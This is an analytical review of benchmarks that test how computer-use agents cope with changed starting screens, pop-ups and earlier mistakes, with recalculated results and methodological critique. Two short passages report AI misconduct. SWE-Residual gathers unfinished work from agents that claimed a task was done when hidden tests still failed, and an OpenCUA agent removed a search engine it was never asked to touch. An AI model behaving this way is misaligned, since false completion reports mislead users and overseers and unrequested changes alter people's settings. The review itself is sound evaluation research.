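WorldGUI justifies changing the starting screen on the grounds that people often ask for help halfway through a job. The annotators chose the starts themselves, though, and nobody knows how often a real user would hand over a spreadsheet with the wrong row selected. Shen and colleagues pursue realism differently in OS-Omni, where tasks may begin with a document open, messages in a mailbox or a file waiting to be moved from one device to another. Set-up programs write much of this material, including past orders, saved notes and existing reviews, directly into the applications' storage.

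Writing the data directly avoids the risk that a scripted click will miss. OS-Omni has 18 purpose-built applications, which appear in 180 of its 300 tasks. In these applications, the set-up program also checks the starting state before the agent takes control. Applications whose behaviour depends on the date use a fixed date. For example, the date in the mock bank is always 1 June 2026, so a payment scheduled for the following week is still pending whenever the test takes place.

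These starts are realistic, but each task has only one, so they are not changed starts in the sense used here. An agent's success shows that it can cope with a full mailbox, but the same task is never run with a different mailbox for comparison. A cluttered starting screen is also as easy to memorise as a tidy one if it never varies. To address memorisation, Shen and colleagues plan to release new tasks in sets of 300, since they expect older tasks to leak into training data. New tasks make it harder to reuse a known solution, but an agent could still solve many of them with general habits, such as opening the File menu to export a document.

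Trace2World shows how a benchmark could vary realistic starts automatically. Wang and colleagues used 1,570 recordings of people at work to build browser copies of 50 phone apps. Each copy has a default value for everything in the app that can change, and a task can replace some of those values at launch:

$$x_0^{(q)} = \text{Reset}(I_{\text{env}}, \delta_q).$$

Here $x_0^{(q)}$ is the starting state for task $q$, $I_{\text{env}}$ is the set of default values and $\delta_q$ is the task's list of changes. If one recording opens on a home page for Xi'an and another on one for Beijing, the simulation treats them as a single page with two possible values for the city.

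Setting values directly could create a state that the real app would never reach, such as a basket whose total doesn't match its contents. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues allow a new value only if a recording began with it or a series of supported operations leads to it from the default state. Of the values changed in their generated tasks, 78% came from recordings and 22% from such operations. No such rule is necessary for WorldGUI, because its scripts click in the real program and so can only produce states it allows. A reachable state may still be unlikely, but the recordings are at least evidence that people start from these screens.

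About 61% of the 768 generated tasks begin with some change to the default state. But each of them also has a new goal, because Wang and colleagues wanted varied training tasks, not a comparison between starts. As with OS-Omni, nobody can tell from the results how much difference the start made. A tester could use the same task generator to make that comparison by keeping the goal and evaluation script fixed and varying only $\delta_q$. The tester could then generate many starts for each task and discard those from which the default plan still succeeds.

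## How much do agents lose when the start is changed?

In WorldGUI, the most successful agent solved 67.6% of tasks from the default start but only 41.0% from changed starts. People's success rate fell much less, from 91.9% to 83.8%. Zhao and colleagues report scores separately for five groups of applications, so these overall figures were calculated by adding up the tasks solved in each group.

### The agents and the human testers

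Zhao and colleagues tested ten combinations of a model and a control program. Four used the team's own program, WorldGUI-Agent, which checks the plan before starting, each step before carrying it out, and each action afterwards. The other six included the control program Agent S2 with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use functions, and UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces.

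WorldGUI-Agent drafted its plan from the user's request, the first screenshot and subtitles that a speech-recognition model produced from the tutorial's narration. It also received a list of buttons and text on the screen with their positions, so it didn't have to find everything in the screenshot. The first screenshot lets the planner drop unnecessary steps. If the tutorial says to open Word's Layout tab and that tab is already open, the plan can leave out the click. When WorldGUI-Agent failed from a changed start, it had therefore seen the changed screen before planning.

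The human testers were the four annotators who had built the benchmark. They watched each tutorial once and attempted tasks only in applications that a colleague had prepared. Each application had one tester, so the human result for a task probably comes from one person's attempt. That person would also have seen several versions of the same task, and merging cells A1 to K1 is easier the second time. An agent normally begins each run with no memory of the last. People who saw only one version of each task might therefore have lost more than 8 points.

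### Working out the totals

Zhao and colleagues list the number of tasks for each application, but not how many in each group use the default start. The percentages give this away. A score of 85.7% on default web tasks fits 18 out of 21, a score of 53.5% on changed web tasks fits 53 out of 99, and 21 and 99 add up to the benchmark's 120 web tasks. The full calculation for WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 is:

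| Applications | Solved from the default start | Solved from changed starts |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 64.4% of 45 = 29 | 37.6% of 218 = 82 |
| Windows | 62.5% of 24 = 15 | 40.4% of 89 = 36 |
| Web | 85.7% of 21 = 18 | 53.5% of 99 = 53 |
| Coding | 63.6% of 11 = 7 | 46.6% of 45 = 21 |
| Media | 60.0% of 10 = 6 | 26.5% of 49 = 13 |
| Total | 75 of 111 = 67.6% | 205 of 500 = 41.0% |

The total of 205 matches a count that Zhao and colleagues give elsewhere, which suggests that the group sizes are right.

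Most of the tasks are changed versions, so this agent's overall score of 45.8% mostly measures performance from changed starts. That is about 54% of the human score of 85.3%, although Zhao and colleagues call it less than half.

The same calculation gives totals for the other agents:

| Agent | Default start | Changed starts | Fall in points | Share of default score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGUI-Agent, GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 26.6 | 39% |
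| WorldGUI-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 31.0% | 27.6 | 47% |
| WorldGUI-Agent, GPT-4o | 43.2% | 22.2% | 21.0 | 49% |
| WorldGUI-Agent, Gemini 2.0 | 29.7% | 16.8% | 12.9 | 43% |
| Agent S2, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 13.2 | 29% |
| Computer-use functions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6% | 20.0% | 19.6 | 50% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.6 | 58% |
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 | 9% |

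Every agent lost a larger share of its default score than people did. The drop in points alone can be misleading, because an agent with a low default score has few points to lose. UI-TARS-1.5 and Agent S2 both fell by about 13 points, but that was well over half of UI-TARS-1.5's score and less than a third of Agent S2's. The same issue came up in *AndroidReality* (2026), a test of eight open-source phone agents, where one small model seemed to handle interruptions unusually well, partly because it completed only 43.1% of tasks without them.

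Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in WorldGUI-Agent raised its scores from both the default and the changed starts. The drop between the two grew from 21.0 to 26.6 points, but shrank from 49% to 39% as a share of the default score. The newer model was therefore more robust in relative terms, though by much less than its higher default score might suggest.

### How solid is the fall?

A fall of 26.6 points is too large to be due to chance. If each task counts as an independent trial, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. That margin is approximate because several changed versions come from the same base task, so their results are probably correlated.

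The mix of applications doesn't explain the fall either. Office tasks are slightly more common among the changed versions, for example, and Windows tasks are slightly less common. Giving the default tasks the same mix would raise the GPT-5.1 agent's score on them only from 67.6% to 67.8%.

Results for individual groups are much less reliable. The media group has only ten default tasks, all involving the VLC media player, so one more success would raise its default score by 10 points.

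The same caution applies to Agent S2's results on Windows. In Settings, its success rate fell from 79% to 56% when the start was changed, by a similar calculation. In File Explorer, it rose slightly, from 60.0% to 64.7%, while WorldGUI-Agent, running the same Claude Sonnet 4 model, fell from 70.0% to 26.5%. File Explorer had only ten default tasks, but the two control programs differed widely on the 34 changed ones, so the loss doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the model.

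The totals don't show how results changed on individual tasks. An agent might fail a task from the default start but solve one of its changed versions, and that gain would hide a loss elsewhere in the totals. Zhao and colleagues don't match results task by task, so it is unclear how many default successes turned into failures.

### Which changes cost the most?

Starting somewhere unrelated to the task reduced success the most. WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 solved 34.1% of these add-step versions, compared with 43.1% of the adjust-step and 52.1% of the trim-step versions. The counts by type include four surplus tasks, but removing all four from any one type would raise its rate by less than two points if the number of successes stayed the same.

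Zhao and colleagues suggest that add-step versions are hardest because the screen differs most from what the plan assumes. These versions also take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to slip. A rough calculation can show how much the extra length matters. Take a task of six steps, the WorldGUI average, and suppose that every step is equally reliable and that one failed step ruins the task. A default score of 67.6% then implies that each step succeeds about 93.7% of the time, and adding one step gives

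$$0.676^{7/6} \approx 0.633.$$

A single extra step would therefore lower the score by only about four points. Bringing it down to 34.1% would take around ten extra steps, but the published examples need only one or two, such as clicking the Home tab. This estimate treats steps as independent and equally hard, which real steps are not, but the extra steps seem to explain only a small part of the drop.

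The agent solved 52.1% of the trim-step versions, about 15 points below its default score, even though these versions leave less work to do. One possible reason is that they come from harder base tasks, since longer tasks offer more steps to complete in advance. The agent's default score on those base tasks would settle the question, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

### Where the agents went wrong

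The clearest failure from a changed start occurred in the Storage Sense task, where a drop-down list covered the System button. Neither the model nor the program that lists on-screen elements could find the button. The agent needed to close the list first, perhaps by clicking on a blank area. Zhao and colleagues report that agents in such cases continued with the wrong plan or gave up early. Agents also overlooked steps that a pre-action had already done, for example when a field was partly filled in.

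Other examples have little to do with the starting state:

- An agent had to set the brightness of some lighting to 70% and couldn't drag the slider to the right place.
- In PowerPoint, it couldn't pick out the centre option in a menu of similar pictures without text.
- When replacing a word throughout a document, it clicked the label "Replace with" instead of the box beside it.

Mistakes like these can happen from any start, so they help to explain why even the best agent failed a third of the default tasks, but not why it did so much worse from the changed starts. Zhao and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count each kind of failure, so the cases can't show how much of the 26.6-point fall comes from misjudging the state of the screen.

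### Starting pages in DigiWorld

DigiWorld tested newer models and can separate the effect of the starting screen from other changes. D'Oro and colleagues built 15 Android apps for it, including email, banking, shopping and travel apps, with 387 task templates such as "send a certain amount to a certain person". Each app has about ten sets of data, ten themes (colours, fonts and spacing) and ten starting pages, such as the home screen or the settings, all of which can vary independently. Together with more than 4,300 specific versions of the tasks, these give over 3.2 million automatically checked configurations. The checks confirm that the names and records in a task exist in the app's data, that the task is possible (for instance, that the account holds enough money for the transfer), and that it isn't already complete.

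In April 2026, D'Oro and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on a sample of these configurations. Claude and Gemini achieved similar overall scores, and GPT-5.4 did clearly worse. To isolate the effect of the starting page, they compared pairs of configurations that differed in nothing else. Their measure is the mean absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(c,c')\in P} \left|\hat p_c - \hat p_{c'}\right|.$$

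Here $P$ is the set of matched pairs, and $\hat p_c$ is the agent's success rate in configuration $c$. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time from the home screen and 50% from the settings page, that pair contributes 20 points. It would also contribute 20 points if the two rates were swapped.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the average shifts across the 15 apps were:

| What changed | Average shift in success rate |
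|---|---|
| Task details | 18.6 points |
| Data | 17.1 points |
| Theme | 16.1 points |
| Starting page | 14.4 points |

On this measure, changing the starting page had slightly less effect than the other three kinds of change. The average shift ranged from 6.1 points in QwikShop, a shopping app, to more than 24 points in the public transport and video apps. Across all three models and all four kinds of change, the averages were between 9 and 21 points.

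D'Oro and colleagues also measured the worst cases by the 90th percentile of the shifts, a size that only one pair in ten exceeds. They plot this for each kind of change but don't state the values. In his talk on the work, D'Oro called frontier models "pretty bad" in the worst case and said that even a different theme or starting screen could change how well they did on a task.

A 14.4-point shift in DigiWorld isn't equivalent to a 14.4-point fall in WorldGUI, because DigiWorld's measure ignores direction and treats all starting pages equally. It shows how much an agent's success rate varies between starting pages, not how much the agent loses by leaving a standard start. Chance also adds to the measured shift. Suppose an agent has exactly a 50% chance of success from each of two starting pages, and a tester runs it 20 times from each, as DigiWorld's main protocol specifies. The two measured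 rates will still differ by about 12.5 points on average. The effect is smaller for tasks that an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails, so subtracting a single amount from 14.4 can't correct for chance.

D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. In data with three runs per configuration, chance explained almost all of the variation between configurations of the same task. After correcting for chance, they estimate that all the environmental changes together produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. The true effect of the starting page on a typical task may therefore be much smaller than 14.4 points, although this estimate is an average and the effect could be large on a few tasks.

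The starts also differ. A DigiWorld start puts the agent on another page of the app, and a few taps will often get it back. WorldGUI also has starts with steps already done, the wrong cells selected or a list covering the button. Its agents also had a tutorial that described the default route. Either difference could make WorldGUI's starts harder to handle.

### What about the models of late 2026?

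Most of the models tested in WorldGUI are now old. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-5.1 from 2025. The three models tested in DigiWorld were current in April 2026, but their developers have since released stronger ones. There appear to be no published WorldGUI scores for models newer than GPT-5.1, so it is unclear whether a fall of 27 points is still typical.

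*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer computer-use agents. Each task adds an unusual rule to an ordinary goal, such as rewriting a notification in a particular letter case. The agent learns the rule from either a written description or a recording of a person applying it. It then works in the situation shown in the recording or in a new one with different content.

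Thirteen computer-use tasks allow a direct comparison between the recorded situation and a new one. After watching the recordings, Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 13 in the recorded situation and 12 in the new one, and GPT-6 Astra solved 13 and 11. The four weaker models averaged 84.6% and 46.2%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell the most, from nine tasks to two.

With written rules, the six models averaged about 65% in the recorded situations and 64% in the new ones, so the new situations weren't harder in general. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weaker models had largely repeated the actions they saw in the recordings. The two strongest models also scored about as well when the whole application had a different layout and navigation. On 37 tasks with recorded rules, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 78.4% to 81.1% and GPT-6 Astra from 75.7% to 73.0%.

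These results suggest that the leading models now depend much less on a demonstrated route than weaker ones do. But the tests change the task's content or the whole application, not just the starting state, and the main comparison has only 13 tasks. An agent could adapt to new content and still mistakenly close a menu that was already open.

*SWE-Residual* is closer in design to a changed-start test, though it uses coding agents and has no graphical interface. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 project states left behind by agents that had declared a task finished when their code still failed the hidden tests. Other agents then received the original request with either a clean copy of the project or the unfinished work. The request and tests were the same in both cases, and nothing told the new agents that an earlier attempt had failed.

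All five agents did worse when they started from unfinished work. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, GPT-6-Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5% and Gemini-3.8-Flash from 72.2% to 20.0%. Across both benchmarks in the study, scores fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points.

These starts are probably harsher than most of WorldGUI's, because Li and colleagues kept only wrong work that the agent producing it had taken to be finished. A spreadsheet with the Data tab open is much less deceptive. Still, newer models can clearly lose a great deal when someone else has begun the job. The ranking of the agents also changed. On the DeepSWE tasks, Gemini-3.8-Flash came first from a clean start but third from the unfinished work, behind GPT-6-Sol and Qwen-3.8-Flash. Qwen-3.8-Flash had the lowest clean-start score of the five agents.

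## What happens when pop-ups and other interruptions appear?

Interruptions lower the scores of strong agents but don't seem to affect people's. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 236 phone tasks with and without unexpected windows, system alerts and jumps to other apps. With these interruptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 74.2% to 64.8%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.9% to 61.9% and GPT-5.4's from 65.3% to 55.1%. People scored 94.1% in both conditions.

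These drops are not directly comparable with those in WorldGUI, which mixes pop-ups with half-finished tasks and wrong tabs, because an agent may handle some of these changes better than others.

### Progress, layout and interruption

Take the earlier task of exporting a document as a PDF. A tester could change the screen in three ways:

- Task progress: the File menu is already open. The remaining steps are different, so the agent has to work out what is left to do.
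- Appearance or layout: the window has moved or the text is smaller. The steps are the same, but the agent has to find the controls again, which tests grounding.
- Interruption: an update notice covers the menu. The agent has to deal with something unrelated to the task and then return to it.

These can overlap. A crash that wipes an unsaved document is an interruption, but it also sets back the task.

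An agent can handle many interruptions while still following a memorised procedure. If it closes any unexpected window and continues from where it stopped, the old steps work again. Closing unexpected windows doesn't help when the File menu is already open. Handling pop-ups is therefore only weak evidence that an agent plans from the current screen.

### Moved and covered windows

OSWorld (2024) tested the effect of window changes on 28 tasks that an agent based on GPT-4V handled relatively well, with a success rate of about 51%. Before each task began, the window was moved or shrunk to its minimum size, or irrelevant programs were opened and maximised. Success fell by 60% to 80%. This must be a relative fall, since the starting rate was only 51%, so the agent still solved roughly 10% to 20% of the tasks.

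The agent selected numbered boxes drawn around the buttons rather than working out coordinates, so inaccurate clicking is unlikely to explain the fall in performance. It could sometimes switch windows, but it failed to maximise the one it needed. Some of the fall may also be due to chance. If the developers picked the tasks because they had gone well in earlier runs, a repeat would probably have gone worse even with the windows untouched.

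Later tests found smaller losses from comparable changes. In *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), opening an unrelated program at the start reduced UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate from 24.2% to 19.3%, a relative fall of about 20%. The cosmetic changes to the OSWorld desktop described earlier had little or no effect on newer models. Neither test exactly repeats the 2024 one, and shrinking a window can hide controls in a way that changing the wallpaper doesn't.

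### Nine everyday corruptions

AgentHijack applies nine "corruptions" to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, which gives 3,321 combinations. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest score without them among the nine existing models tested:

| Corruption | What the test program does | Success rate | Fall from 24.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | Draws a window on the screenshot | 10.3% | 13.9 points |
| Screen lock | Locks the computer before the task | 10.5% | 13.7 points |
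| Resolution | Halves the screenshot's width and height | 11.7% | 12.5 points |
| Extra application | Opens an unrelated program | 19.3% | 5.0 points |
| Minimised windows | Minimises everything at step 3 | 20.8% | 3.4 points |
| Network error | Blocks outside connections | 22.0% | 2.2 points |
| Accidental touch | Clicks a random button at step 3 | 22.5% | 1.7 points |
| Subtitle | Draws a caption on the screenshot | 22.8% | 1.5 points |
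| Marks | Draws 50 red stars on the screenshot | 23.3% | 0.9 points |

The average score across the nine corruptions is 18.1%, a quarter below the clean score. Sun and colleagues give 18.7%, an average that also includes the clean score. The smallest drops are only three to six tasks and could easily be due to chance.

Pop-ups, screen locks and resolution changes account for nearly three quarters of the total fall, and all three tests are somewhat artificial. The pop-up exists only in the screenshot sent to the agent, so a click on its OK button lands on whatever is really there. It covers up to a quarter of the screen and shows an instruction to click at certain coordinates, but the published procedure has no way to close it. The agent does best by ignoring it, whereas real pop-ups often have to be closed. Sun and colleagues took their method of drawing the pop-up from research on deliberate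 pop-up attacks against agents, which is a separate subject.

The resolution test has a similar problem because it shrinks the screenshot but not the desktop. An agent that measures coordinates on the smaller screenshot will miss its target unless the control program scales them back up.

UI-TARS can't complete most tasks when the screen is locked, because its instructions don't include the password. It still scored 10.5%, perhaps because about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design and an agent passes them by declaring failure. A network error also rules out some tasks that need a live website. A low score in these conditions therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed to adapt, although Sun and colleagues did observe agents repeating the same useless actions.

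The same model's performance dropped much less when the interruptions were real windows. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced OSWorld-Noisy, which simulates another person using the computer while the agent works. Scripts open folders, take notes or trigger notifications, but they can't type into windows they didn't open or touch the files the evaluation script checks. With one interruption per task, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 61 of 300 tasks, compared with 68 without interruptions.

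This result may understate the damage, because a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Suppose interruptions halve an agent's chance of success on a single attempt, from 40% to 20%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts falls much less:

$$1-0.6^8 \approx 0.98, \qquad 1-0.8^8 \approx 0.83.$$

A user who gets only one attempt would notice the difference far more than this measure suggests.

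### Interruptions on Android phones

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts 152 tasks in popular Android apps for shopping, maps, travel and social media. When chosen words appear on the screen, its test program opens a dialog, such as a battery warning, a network alert or an update notice. The agent's answer can affect what happens next. For example, when the map app asks for the user's location, accepting leads to the settings page and refusing closes the app.

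Chen and colleagues report overall success rates and the share of originally solved tasks that each model still solved with interruptions. Together, these give the number of tasks each model lost and gained:

| Model | Solved without interruptions | Solved with interruptions | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
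| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

An interruption rarely makes a task easier, so the gains are probably mostly ordinary variation between runs, and some of the losses must be too. UI-TARS kept only 48% of the tasks it had originally solved, but it might have lost quite a few of the others in a second run without interruptions. AgentCPM-GUI had 55 losses and only 5 gains, so the interruptions clearly caused most of its losses.

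In these tests, the models chose their actions from screenshots but took the coordinates from an XML file, a structured description similar to an accessibility tree. Chen and colleagues also tested two models with screenshots alone:

| Model and input | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot and XML | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshot only | 45.3% | 41.3% |
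| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, screenshot and XML | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, screenshot only | 56.6% | 19.7% |

The structured XML file raised every score, but it didn't consistently reduce the losses from interruptions. Interruptions cut Gemini's score by 15% with the file and 9% without it, and AgentCPM-GUI's by 55% with the file and 65% without it. The file gives exact coordinates, so poor grounding can't explain most of AgentCPM-GUI's loss.

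### Forty-two kinds of noise

*RealGUINoise* covers a wider range of disturbances. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 42 kinds of "noise", from small text and cookie banners to incoming calls and misleading buttons, to 172 tasks on copies of websites and 35 in Android apps. They tested seven agent frameworks, or control programs. Six ran GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's own computer-use program ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each framework attempted each task three times with noise and three times without, taking at most ten steps per attempt.

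A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded (pass@3). The relative loss, the share of the clean score lost to noise, ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web framework, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone framework. AppAgent's score fell from 40.0% to 8.6%, or from 14 solved tasks to 3. Mobile-Agent-E, the other phone framework, also solved 14 clean tasks but still solved 9 with noise. Both ran the same model, so the framework seems to matter a great deal, although the two differed by only six tasks under noise.

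Noise that affected timing caused the largest relative loss, 35.3%, and visual noise caused the smallest, 16.0%. Wu and colleagues count cookie banners and autoplaying videos as visual noise, so these figures don't cleanly separate interruptions from changes in appearance. Some individual types of noise, including incoming calls, reduced the number of successes to zero. But the test had only 35 phone tasks spread over seven types of noise, so that could mean losing just a few tasks.

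### How different is a noisy run?

Wu and colleagues also measured how much noise changed the agents' actions. Their Action Difference Rate, or ADR, treats each step as a combination of the screen before it, the action and the screen after it. GPT-5.5 lines up the clean and noisy runs and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S+D+I}{N_{\text{clean}}}.$$

$S$ is the number of steps that differ, $D$ the number missing from the noisy run, $I$ the number added, and $N_{\text{clean}}$ the length of the clean run. If a clean run takes five steps and the noisy run adds one click to close a pop-up, the ADR is $1/5 = 0.2$, so even a perfect response can have an ADR above zero.

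When both runs succeeded, the average ADR was 0.81, or about four edits for every five clean steps. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that noise substantially changes what agents do. But agents often vary their route without any noise, and the study doesn't report how much the clean runs differed. If two clean runs typically had an ADR of 0.7, for example, noise would add only about 0.1. Wu and colleagues ran every clean task three times, so they could measure this difference from their existing recordings.

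One result suggests the baseline may be fairly low. When the only noise was a shadow behind the text, successful pairs of runs had an average ADR of 0.24, compared with 1.40 for a fake search bar. A shadow should hardly affect which steps a task needs, so the shadow figure is a rough substitute for comparing two clean runs. But each type of noise appeared in only a few tasks, and those tasks may have differed in how many routes they allowed.

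Wu and colleagues checked the calculation by deleting, inserting and replacing steps in recordings, and the results matched the number of edits they made. This shows the counting works, but it doesn't provide the missing baseline.

A low ADR isn't necessarily good, either. AppAgent had the lowest average ADR, 0.79, and also the lowest success rate with noise. Self-Operating Computer had the highest ADR, 1.34, and the highest success rate, 71.4%. An agent that gives up early makes few extra moves, while one that recovers may make many.

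### Four ways to fail at a pop-up

An agent may never see a brief pop-up, because most agents receive one screenshot after each action. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 149 desktop tasks in which important events can appear and disappear between screenshots. In one, a login page briefly displays a cache error and a prompt to refresh. An agent that misses the message keeps clicking Login, and reading the next screenshot more carefully wouldn't help because the message is gone.

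An agent can misread a pop-up even when the screenshot shows it. In AgentHijack, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on a pop-up although the button it needed was in full view. When the test program minimised the agent's window, the agent noticed that the window had gone but wrongly concluded that its own previous action had closed it.

An agent may also understand the pop-up but fail to close it. This probably happens with RealGUINoise's "Small Close" type, which, judging by its name, has an undersized close button. Among runs that still succeeded, it had the highest ADR of any type, 1.60, as expected if agents needed several tries to hit the button.

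Finally, an agent can deal with the pop-up and then fail to resume its task. Chen and colleagues tested this with update notices. When the notice offered both "Install Now" and "Close", Qwen2.5-VL-7B still solved 96% of the tasks it had solved without interruptions. When "Install Now" was the only choice, so that the agent had to go through the installation and then return to the task, it solved 41%. AgentCPM-GUI's rate fell from 82% to 9%.

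GUI-Robust, an earlier collection of 5,318 tasks, can't detect this last failure. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the dataset inserts a picture of an alert into a recorded run, and the agent has to choose its next action. Even if the agent chooses wrongly, it receives the correct next screenshot, so it never has to recover from the mistake.

A tester could tell the four failures apart with a live pop-up by checking whether any screenshot contained it, how the agent described it, whether the pop-up closed, and what the agent did next. In a second set of runs, the test program could close the pop-up itself. If the agent still failed as often, it probably had trouble resuming the task rather than finding the close button.

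An agent can appear to recover from an app crash and then make a mistake, as GPT-4o did in D-GARA. It had typed a search term when the app crashed. It recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term. The box now held the app's own suggestion. Chen and colleagues think the model relied on its record of having typed the term and ignored what the box now contained. This resembles following a memorised procedure, except that the outdated information came from the agent's own earlier steps in the same run.

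## Do agents notice steps already done, or done wrongly?

Agents often fail to notice that a step has already been done or was done wrongly. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* introduces GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark in which agents take over tasks after an earlier step has gone wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus acknowledged the mistake most often, in 65.4% of cases, while GPT-5.1 did so in 33.9%. Unlike WorldGUI's agents, these agents received a record of the earlier steps, which makes it harder to tell whether they were responding to the screen or to the record.

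### Inherited state and recorded history

An agent can start partway through a task in two ways. With an inherited state, someone else has done the earlier steps and the agent has no record of them. With a recorded history, the agent also receives a list of earlier actions, presented as its own. WorldGUI's changed starts are inherited states.

In the earlier PDF example, an agent that starts with the File menu already open can learn this only from the screenshot, while an agent whose record ends in "clicked File" can also infer it from the record. The right action is therefore weaker evidence that an agent has understood the screen when the agent has a record.

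A record can also be wrong, because it usually lists what an agent meant to do, and a click can miss. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that was changing a document's font to Times New Roman. After an error, a recovery attempt was supposed to bring back the open font list, but it left a terminal window covering the list. The agent had a note that the earlier state had been restored, and its history ended with the list open. It scrolled down to look for the font, although the screenshot showed the terminal.

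In other cases, the record is the better evidence. *ProBench* (2025), another benchmark for GUI agents, found that agents often kept clicking a search box they had already selected, because the screenshots before and after the click looked similar. They could have known from their own record that it was time to start typing. An agent therefore has to use both the record and the screenshot, and notice when they conflict.

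### Taking over after a mistake

To build GUI-RobustEval, researchers collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Human experts looked for the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. They sorted the causes into 11 types, using more than one label where necessary. This produced 1,216 test cases.

The cases differ in error depth, which is the number of steps (0, 1, 3 or 5) that the original agent took after its mistake. At depth 3, for example, the test program replays the correct steps, the mistake and three further steps. It then hands over the machine and the record to the agent under test, which has to finish the task within 50 steps, including the replayed ones.

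The benchmark has two main measures:

$$\text{Error-Awareness Rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the agent at once acknowledges the mistake}}{\text{all cases}}$$

$$\text{Post-Error Success Rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the agent completes the task}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The model Qwen3-VL-Plus judges awareness from the agent's first piece of reasoning after the handover. In a check of 200 samples, it agreed with human judges at least 96% of the time, so its own high score is unlikely to come from favouring itself.

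| Agent | Acknowledged the mistake | Success at depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

GPT-5.1 noticed mistakes about as often alone as with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds where to click, but its success rate was more than twice as high with Jedi-7B. Much of GPT-5.1's difficulty in recovering therefore came from grounding, or working out where to click, rather than from failing to notice mistakes.

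*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* calls awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but GUI-Owl-7B acknowledged the mistake in only 5.9% of cases and still completed about 11% of tasks on average at depths 1, 3 and 5. It may have noticed some mistakes later, or corrected them without saying so. The Error-Awareness Rate therefore measures early, stated recognition, and an agent can sometimes succeed without it.

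Success fell by between 39% and 64% from depth 0 to depth 5 for the agents in the table. The researchers suggest this happens because the machine drifts further from the goal and the longer record of mistaken steps misleads the agent. The test can't separate these causes because both grow with depth. A tester could separate them by giving the agent the same damaged state with and without the record.

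It is also unclear what depth 0 means. In one description the replay ends with the mistake, while in another it contains only correct steps. If there is no mistake at depth 0, that column shows how well each agent does on the same tasks without an error to repair. Otherwise, the benchmark has no error-free comparison, and some agents may have failed because the tasks were hard, not because they couldn't repair the mistake.

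Comparisons between agents are less reliable than the trend for each agent. The researchers had to convert every record into each agent's expected format, and some agents may have handled the converted records better than others.

### Which mistakes are hardest to repair?

Planning mistakes and misjudged progress are harder to repair than bad clicks. The following success rates are averages over five agents and all depths:

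| Earlier mistake | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Typing the wrong text | 45.4% |
| Clicking the wrong button or menu item | 43.1% |
| Taking an action that changes nothing | 42.6% |
| Skipping a necessary step | 28.6% |
| Entering or choosing a wrong value | 22.8% |
| Working on the wrong file, cells or slide | 12.7% |
| Failing to stop when the task is finished or impossible | 11.1% |

A wrong value can be hard to spot because the program may carry out the command normally. In one case, an agent had to save a report on computer use to the desktop. It typed a command with the right filename but no folder, so the report went to the user's home folder. The screen showed no error.

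In another case, the agent had to install an extension in a code editor. It opened the correct panel but didn't notice that it had, and tried to open it again. This time it clicked the File menu by mistake and searched there for an installation command that didn't exist.

Failing to stop, which has a low score, is the failure closest to the problem in WorldGUI's trim-step tasks, although only 13 runs have this label. In one of them, the user wanted to prevent a website from opening when the browser started. The recorded actions had already changed the right setting and then moved on to other settings. An OpenCUA model took over from there, continued in the wrong direction and removed Bing from the browser's list of search engines.

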